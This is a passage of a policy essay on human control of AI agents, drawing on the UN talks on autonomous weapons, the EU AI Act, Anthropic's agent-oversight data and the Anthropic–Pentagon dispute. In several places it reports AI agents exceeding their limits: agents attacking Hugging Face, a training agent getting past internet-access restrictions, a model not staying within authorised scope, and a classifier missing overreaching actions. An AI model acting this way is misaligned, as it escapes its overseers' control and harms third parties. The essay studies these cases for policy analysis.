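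On 1 September 2026, specialists at a side event during the expert group's final session compared the EU Act with South Korea's framework law on AI to see how human judgement and control could work in practice for weapons.

Lawmakers can pass rules on functions without agreeing on what an autonomous agent is, which they would have to do to ban full autonomy. These rules also reach simple systems that do serious harm, such as the courier company's agent. But they apply only to harms that somebody has thought to list. Mitchell and colleagues worry about an agent that could override human control, whatever its task. A law that prohibited only particular decisions, such as firing employees, would let a company run an office agent that was free to rewrite its own limits, as long as it made none of those decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have appeared on a list of forbidden decisions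 either. Hacking is already a crime, but hacking laws generally require a guilty state of mind, and the operators had not meant their agents to attack anyone.

A legislature could cover more of this by adding a containment rule like part (a) of the illustrative prohibition. Developers could still build agents with any level of autonomy and sell them to customers who could contain them. This would not satisfy Mitchell and colleagues, who doubt that the most autonomous agents would stay contained.

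The word "alone" in a law like California's is also easy to satisfy. The courier company could keep its agent and pay a manager to approve each night's list of dismissals without reading it.

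## Saying what human control requires

A manager who approves a list of dismissals without reading it complies with a rule that a person must make the decision. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, raised this problem in 2013. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until ministers explained what kind of control they had in mind. The group proposed "meaningful human control" over every individual attack.

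The proposal let states discuss what people must do instead of which machines to ban. Governments that disagreed about whether a naval gun was autonomous could still agree that someone should control it. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, so a rule about people fitted that law. Such a rule would not go out of date when engineers found a new way to build the weapon, and a government could accept it without admitting it owned anything objectionable. By November 2024 the expert group's draft treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the group's final week, Panama said that states had created the group precisely to regulate weapons that would operate without such control.

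### Three standards

Article 36 later divided its standard into parts. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the attack's intended result. A person must decide in time and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also holds that a key part of meaningful control is that users understand how a system works.

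The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it sets no minimum. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the American position, explains that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the mission and the weapon's individual functions. A system defending a base against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. American officials argue that existing law requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard would handicap their forces against enemies who ignored it.

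In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan explained in September that care describes how a person behaves, whereas control requires the capacity to affect what the weapon does. A commander could therefore act with great care while using a weapon that nobody can stop.

The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, compromised on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It kept the campaigners' word "control" and added a qualifier that gave the United States some of the flexibility it wanted. The group's December 2025 draft listed measures to specify what the phrase meant, but said only that states "should" take them, which is weaker than "must". A person would assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. The people using the weapon would have to be able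 to anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on targets, time and area. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even by learning during the mission. Someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would need a mechanism to disable or destroy itself.

Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to search an area near a hospital for enemy radars. Under Article 36's standard, the operator would have to understand what the munition treats as a radar, know about the hospital and be able to call off the attack if the situation changed. Under the American directive, a commander might make every necessary judgement before launch. Under the December draft, a person would assess whether the attack was lawful, the crew would limit the search, and the munition would need an off switch or a way to disable itself. None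 of the three necessarily requires anyone to approve the strike.

States also disagreed about whether the law already contained such a standard. The United States said it did not. Britain accepted that humanitarian law does not expressly require human control, but thought control was essential for complying with it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Article 36 replied that the CCW exists to make new rules, so the lack of an existing rule was a poor objection. Some observers found the compromise too weak, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records calls to state that people must always retain judgement and control. After the March 2026 session, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, still counted the human role among the fundamental disagreements, and blamed geopolitical tension and arms manufacturers' interests.

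### The last week's argument about "control"

In the final week the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits and decide to activate it. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan objected that if only "judgment" was described as human, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. In a statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both words.

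The next sentence, which was more important, allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway took this to mean that a judgement before activation was sufficient, although attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a commander who made the determination in good faith could meet the requirement whatever the weapon did next. Israel, by contrast, worried that the sentence required a human determination for each use, which it said the law does not require.

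Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered with the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Norway replied that the Irish wording did not require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. This answers Singapore only if the law requires no new judgement during those few seconds.

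According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's representative said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A crew could do this for a ship's gun by checking that no airliners are near, restricting the gun to fast objects coming towards the ship and switching it off afterwards. This is much harder for a munition that searches a town for several hours, because the crew cannot know who will be there.

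Delegations then disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum and pointed out that they set no precise thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to describe them as examples to use "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's introductory wording for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and the group reached consensus through this ambiguity.

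### What states agreed, and how Turkey and Russia read it

According to a United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the adopted text the following week, he said that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specified how people exercise them, and listed relevant measures. His summary suggests that the reversed order survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the relevant law more narrowly, as only humanitarian law. On either account, the test is whether people have done enough to keep the attack lawful. The word "meaningful" had been dropped long before, and UNODA listed a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

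Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. That reading leaves each state with whatever it already believed the law to require. Turkey added that the references do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This was hardly controversial, since Norway and Pakistan, which wanted stronger wording, had said the same. Turkey also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and "self-protection", within limits that a person authorised earlier. "Self-protection" could permit a good deal if it includes shooting at whatever threatens the weapon.

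At the meeting where the chair presented the text, Russia said that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. This lets Russia endorse the requirement and also decide what it means. If another government said that Russian operators had too little control, Russia could answer that it had chosen a different method. Austria warned the meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

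### When practice sets the standard

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that military practice may matter more than diplomatic texts. Research on international norms usually focuses on public debate, in which states argue about what is right and then adopt a rule. Bode and Huelss describe a less visible way for norms to form. Engineers and officers divide tasks between the operator and the machine, mostly for speed and efficiency, and crews train with that arrangement until it becomes routine. When diplomats later discuss how much human control is appropriate, the routine already seems reasonable, though nobody has defended it in public.

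Air defence is their main example. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had gradually reduced what operators could contribute. The systems work too fast for a person to deliberate and are too complex for most crews to understand fully, yet crews must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time to doubt its classification and their training gave them little reason to. Governments nevertheless continued to cite air defences as an acceptable use of autonomy.

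Singapore's intervention in September 2026 fits this account closely, because it cited a weapon already in service as the reason a stronger standard was "impossible to operationalise". But states may accept a supervisor's limited role in missile defence because the targets are missiles, without accepting it for weapons that target people. Military practice can support restrictions too, as when the ICRC defended the draft's measures by arguing that armed forces already apply them to existing autonomous weapons. It is also difficult to show that practice caused the diplomats' standard, since the military need for speed could explain both.

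### What is documented on the battlefield

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021 UN experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with armed drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". They wrote that the weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data connection to an operator. Many newspapers reported this as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The UN experts did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or report that one killed anybody. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The report is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but the autonomous attack is unconfirmed.

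Drones that guide themselves in the final phase of an attack are well documented in Ukraine. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported estimates that this guidance had raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A pilot has normally chosen the target, and there is much less evidence of drones that choose targets themselves. The makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* in October 2023 that it had attacked vehicles without human oversight on a small scale, but nobody outside the war effort has confirmed this claim.

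*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026), an AFP report on the September 2026 agreement, states as a general fact that countries already use weapons that select and attack targets. That is correct if these include missile defences and radar-seeking munitions. It does not contradict the experts who knew of no confirmed attack on people.

The reports about Israel's Lavender system raise a different concern, because a person approved every target. Lavender identified suspected militants in Gaza from data about them. The Lieber Institute analysis repeats reports that it produced tens of thousands of names with an error rate of about 10%, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. These details come from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine +972, and the Israeli army has denied using AI to identify militants. If the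 officers' account is accurate, Lavender would not meet any definition of an autonomous weapon, and the approvals would satisfy a rule requiring a human to make the decision.

### Agents that prepare the decision

Software agents may weaken human judgement before anyone decides on an attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents that combine battlefield data from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports. Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armies. They take the initiative, for instance by sending another drone when the data look doubtful. They interpret conflicting and unstructured information. They break a general goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events unfold. They also remember what worked before.

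In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent to find out which. Older software would have needed someone to program that goal in advance. The agent can search all the camera feeds, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing and report the most probable truck. The commander still decides what to do, but the agent has chosen where to look, what counted as evidence and when it had enough. Davidovic argues that these choices leave the commander too little to judge.

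She concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with context-appropriate human judgement and control in lethal settings. She also considers banning their use for combining data and managing battles, but rejects this as unrealistic and looks for ways to reduce the risk.

Commanders have always depended on staff to decide which reports reach them, which is an obvious objection to Davidovic's argument. Human analysts may differ from agents because a commander can question them about what they left out, and because they work slowly enough for others to notice mistakes. Davidovic's argument is conceptual, and measuring how much judgement agents displace would take experiments with real staff. She acknowledges that nobody outside the armed forces knows how widely armies use agents, and she finds no public evidence that Lattice, a command system sold by the American company Anduril, has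 a language-model agent at its centre. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Her case also shows a gap in the set of elements. If an agent recommends a vehicle as a target and an officer approves it, a person has determined the specific target. The weapon that strikes it would probably fall outside the characterisation in paragraph 25, so the control requirement for autonomous weapons would not apply.

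### Three ways to supervise an agent

Civilian users can control an agent in roughly three ways. They can approve every action, approve only the consequential ones, or let the agent work while they watch and keep the power to stop it. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. Under the first arrangement, an accountant confirms each file the agent opens and each payment it makes. Under the second, she confirms only payments to new suppliers or above a certain amount. Under the third, the agent pays everything while she follows a list on her screen.

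When people must approve every action an agent takes, approval tends to become a habit. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But someone who has approved thirteen requests out of fourteen has little reason to read the next one closely.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on its models. New users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic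 interprets this as a move from approving steps in advance to monitoring and stepping in when necessary.

That interpretation is plausible, though the data cannot show whether the interruptions came in time or caught the mistakes that mattered. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Programmers who approve actions automatically may still review the finished code. Still, the pattern resembles Bode and Huelss's account of air defence. Users have moved towards supervision because it is quicker, and Anthropic, which sells the product, cites their behaviour when it advises governments against requiring approval of every action.

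Approving only consequential actions seems the best compromise, if there are few of them. In the same study, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need approval about eight times, few enough for a person to read each request. However, Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and often could not see what else the customer's software did. It estimated that 73% of the actions came from agents with some human involvement, which could range from close review to only setting the task.

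Someone must also decide which actions are consequential. Claude Code now has a mode in which a second AI model makes this choice and blocks actions that look dangerous. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second model missed 17%. The user no longer has to answer hundreds of requests, but a machine now decides when a person is needed. A series of steps that each look harmless can also cause serious damage without triggering a request.

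The power to stop an agent helps only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment, but it identified them as its own only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. An accountant supervising an agent that pays invoices is better placed to notice a problem because she sees each payment, though a fraudulent one may go through before she can stop it.

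### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has already written a human-oversight requirement for civilian AI into Article 14 of its AI Act. The article will apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, once the Act's delayed high-risk rules take effect. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

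The Act does not specify how much oversight is enough. Measures must be "commensurate" with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves about as much room for interpretation as "context-appropriate" does in the weapons talks. A company might comply with one trained reviewer per hundred daily decisions, or per thousand. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another bodily feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts certain police and border uses. Legislators could set a number there because they had a single task in mind.

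Article 14 does not define full autonomy, because its coverage depends on a system's purpose. A simple program that ranks job applicants is covered, while a coding agent that runs unsupervised for days usually is not. The weapons negotiators could not avoid the question this way, and had to settle both which weapons their text covered and what control over them meant.

A general rule requiring human control of agents would probably lead to the same two disputes. A developer could say, as Israel did about weapons, that people had exercised control through the design and the initial settings. A critic would want someone to be able to intervene while the agent runs. Mitchell and colleagues' call for "meaningful human oversight" is compatible with either position.

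Disputes about control are still easier to split into separate questions than disputes about autonomy. Legislators can decide separately whether the supervisor must see an action before it happens, how long she has to refuse it, whether she can undo it and how many agents she may watch at once. For example, they could require prior approval for bank transfers and the deletion of records, but only a stop button for drafting documents. They would need to revise each answer as agents became faster, and the American objection that no single level of control suits every task would apply to any figure set for all tasks. In the accountant's case, a limit on how many payments she may approve in an hour would do more than a general duty to exercise meaningful control.

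## Winning support from the people who build and use the systems

Developers have to build a limit on an accountant's approvals into the product, and customers have to accept slower payments. The weapons campaign also needed help from people who make the technology, and many gave it readily. Between 2015 and 2018, thousands of AI researchers, more than a hundred company founders and eventually Google publicly opposed autonomous weapons or weapons work in general. Few of them were selling such weapons, whereas the companies that develop AI agents would have to give up part of what they sell.

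### What Russell tried

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described his years with the campaign in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). When Human Rights Watch asked for his support in February 2013, he suggested starting with a code of conduct that would bar computer scientists from designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. The rule seemed obvious to him, but he came to see that arguments on the merits have little influence in arms control, where governments pursue competing interests.

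Russell appealed to those interests when he spoke to CCW delegates in 2015. Campaigners were then saying that autonomous weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but his colleagues in robotics thought 18 months at most. He argued that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all because none would need a supervisor. That would make them a cheap weapon of mass destruction. American scientists had made a similar argument about biological weapons to President Johnson in 1966, and President Nixon renounced those weapons in 1969.

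The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the American and British delegations did not. Russell suspects that the United States and Britain wanted to stay militarily superior to any enemy that developed AI weapons. A country that leads in a technology can agree that it would be disastrous in everyone's hands and still hope to control who gets it. Russell also came to think that the campaign made a strategic mistake by emphasizing accidental attacks on civilians early on, because this distracted people from the danger of deliberate mass killing.

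In 2017, Russell and his colleagues tried to reach the public with *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In the film, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny killer drone, and unknown attackers use such drones against students and members of Congress. Millions of people watched it, and news outlets gradually began to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with its drones instead of the Terminator. At the CCW, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why delegates were discussing science fiction.

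By late 2019 Russell had decided that repeating the same case more forcefully was useless. He joined a small meeting of supporters and opponents of a ban at the physicist Max Tegmark's home in Boston. They considered banning only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. This would have outlawed swarms of small drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to push constantly against the size limit and feared that the rule would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

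A similar compromise on civilian agents could limit how many one person may run at once, since software has no weight to regulate. It would address the same danger, that a single operator could do harm on a scale that used to require an organisation.

### From open letters to a pledge

In July 2015 Russell and other researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It was signed by 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. The signatories also had a professional reason to object, because the weapons could turn the public against AI, which would harm their main work and deprive society of AI's benefits.

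The founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the CCW in August 2017, as its new expert group was preparing to meet. They urged states to find a way to protect people from the weapons, but they did not explicitly call for a ban or commit their companies to anything.

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge that went further by committing the signatories themselves. More than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google-owned DeepMind and its founders signed. Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories kept the promise, and it did not rule out software that recommends targets to a person.

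Even an arms manufacturer could take this position and go on selling fighter aircraft and submarines. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate decisions to kill to machines and promised that his company would never allow it.

### How Google's staff won, and what has changed

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles in which it ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. In October it withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

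Belfield attributes this success partly to the workers' bargaining power. AI specialists were scarce, with estimates of the number worldwide ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000, and a company could not operate without them. Google also depended on consumers, who might react to bad publicity, whereas a firm like Palantir depended on a few large clients. The specialists were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Academics had similar leverage. In April 2018, 50 researchers threatened to stop working with the South Korean university KAIST over its partnership with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

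Belfield compares the staff to a "veto player", someone who must agree before anything can change. The government and Google's management had apparently thought only they needed to agree. But the staff's veto covered only Google, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

Google's commitment lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI division and a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in a joint blog post that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. He had signed the 2018 pledge, but it covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so the new policy does not necessarily break it.

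Belfield expected the supply of specialists to grow and the issue to become more political, and he was unsure whether the AI community would stay united. Employers have since become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. AI may also be weakening the bargaining power of the people who build it. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the company had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, with more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so losing a large group of them would still hurt it.

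Two of Belfield's other conditions look less favorable for a campaign about agents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that large business customers, those spending at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. By Belfield's reasoning, such a company is less exposed to public opinion than Google was. Staff who hold shares in an agent developer also have a financial interest in its main product, whereas Google's engineers could oppose Maven without threatening the business that paid them.

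### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's management refused the US military, and the government responded by punishing the company. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude models in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and in September 2025 demanded them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

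Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. This objection is weaker than the 2018 pledge, whose signatories held that a machine should never make the decision to kill, because the company could drop it once models improve. The Pentagon said that it must be free to use technology it acquires for any lawful purpose and would not let private vendors dictate how. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) values the contract at up to $200 million.

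On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and sent formal notices under two separate laws on 4 March. Days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War.

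The armed forces nevertheless kept using Claude. In late March the Washington Post reported that it was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was using it to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. CNBC also reported that Anthropic's models had supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Such support could range from summarising intelligence to ranking targets, and neither of Anthropic's two exclusions clearly rules out this work if people decide what to bomb. The company's stand on autonomous weapons therefore did little to stop agents from shaping decisions before commanders make them, which is the problem Davidovic describes.

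Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate".

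On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon believed the contract authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

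On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians, who said that the company's position conformed with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

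That designation stands for now. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that it was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are far broader than the two exclusions in Anthropic's petition, though he may have meant the terms for ordinary customers, including defence contractors.

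The Washington ruling could also affect limits on agents. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company does not want it to perform. A developer that trained its agents never to change their own limits would be doing much the same. If the Pentagon bought those agents and wanted the limit removed, the developer could presumably face the same penalty. A statute requiring the limit would protect the developer better than a company policy would, because the Pentagon demanded only lawful uses.

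### What agents earn

The contract that Anthropic put at risk was worth about 1% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. The refusal became much more expensive when the government responded by blacklisting the company, which by Anthropic's own estimate has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

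A restriction on agents would affect the main business of companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. In its prospectus, the company attributed its growth partly to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, products that carry out complex tasks. It also said it wanted to move beyond conversation to systems that do multi-step professional work independently, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

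Most customers pay by usage. An agent that works through the night uses the models far more than a person who asks a few questions, so requiring agents to wait for approval would probably reduce the developer's income as well as its customers' output. But these revenue figures also include chatbots and supervised tools. In Anthropic's study of agent use, most actions came from agents with some human involvement. A ban on running agents without human involvement would therefore affect a minority of those actions, though they may belong to the part of the market that developers most want to expand.

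Anthropic acknowledges the danger of this expansion, warning investors that as AI systems become more autonomous, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that AI's capabilities could outpace safety (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

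Anthropic's structure gives it some freedom to forgo profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Outside investors therefore could not easily force the company to keep selling fully autonomous agents if the founders decided to stop, though the company would still bear the cost of stopping alone.

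### The customers who would have to give something up

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. Its existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year. These businesses could lobby against a restriction themselves and describe specific work that it would interrupt.

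Customers could still support some limits. A hospital or bank bears part of the damage when an agent deletes its records. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A business that cannot insure against an agent's mistakes has reason to want records of what the agent did and a reliable way to stop it. It has much less reason to support a law that takes away an agent it finds useful and believes it can control.

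### Slowing down without giving agents up

Developers have made some sacrifices for safety. In July 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the speed of AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

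Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, posted "Dario is right", which does not commit his company to any action. Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

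Anthropic kept to the same position in its prospectus the following month. In thezvi's reading, it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but thinks the whole industry must carry out the rest of the pacing programme together. Evaluators inside a company could discover and report that an agent is dangerous, but the commitment to admit them doesn't forbid the company to build or sell any kind of agent. An agreed pace would slow the arrival of more capable models, but customers could still run existing ones without approval.

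The pauses after the summer's security breaches went further because they stopped actual work. Axios reported that in August OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies changed how they trained and tested models, but neither gave up agents as a product.

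OpenAI's next pause came closer to a renunciation, but it was temporary. In late September, after an agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI was suspending much of its own use of these models as agents. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

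A company loses sales when it shelves a finished model, so this is better evidence of restraint than an essay. It also shows the kind of restriction developers accept most easily, in which the company itself decides that a particular model is not safe enough and can reverse the decision later. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give up a whole category of agents, including those that have passed every test.

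### Would developers block a restriction?

Legislators can outvote an AI company's allies and pass a law that the company opposes, whereas any single government can block a decision in the CCW. To stop such a law, developers would have to rely on lobbying, customers' complaints and the argument that foreign rivals will take over the market. Military powers make a similar argument about autonomous weapons, and the same governments may accept this one.

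Developers do not oppose all regulation, though. Amodei has called for rules covering every American company that develops the most advanced models. But Anthropic also told investors that "sweeping regulatory responses" to an AI accident could hurt its business. A company can want safety requirements that also bind its competitors and still fear a law that prohibits what it sells.

Developers would probably accept duties to keep records, provide a stop button and test whether agents can escape from an isolated network, especially since some already do these things. They would probably resist a rule against letting customers switch off approvals, because customers want that setting and developers earn money when agents work without stopping. The states that were reluctant about a weapons treaty behaved similarly in September, when they accepted a text that required little of them.

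### Could a few companies agree faster than 128 states?

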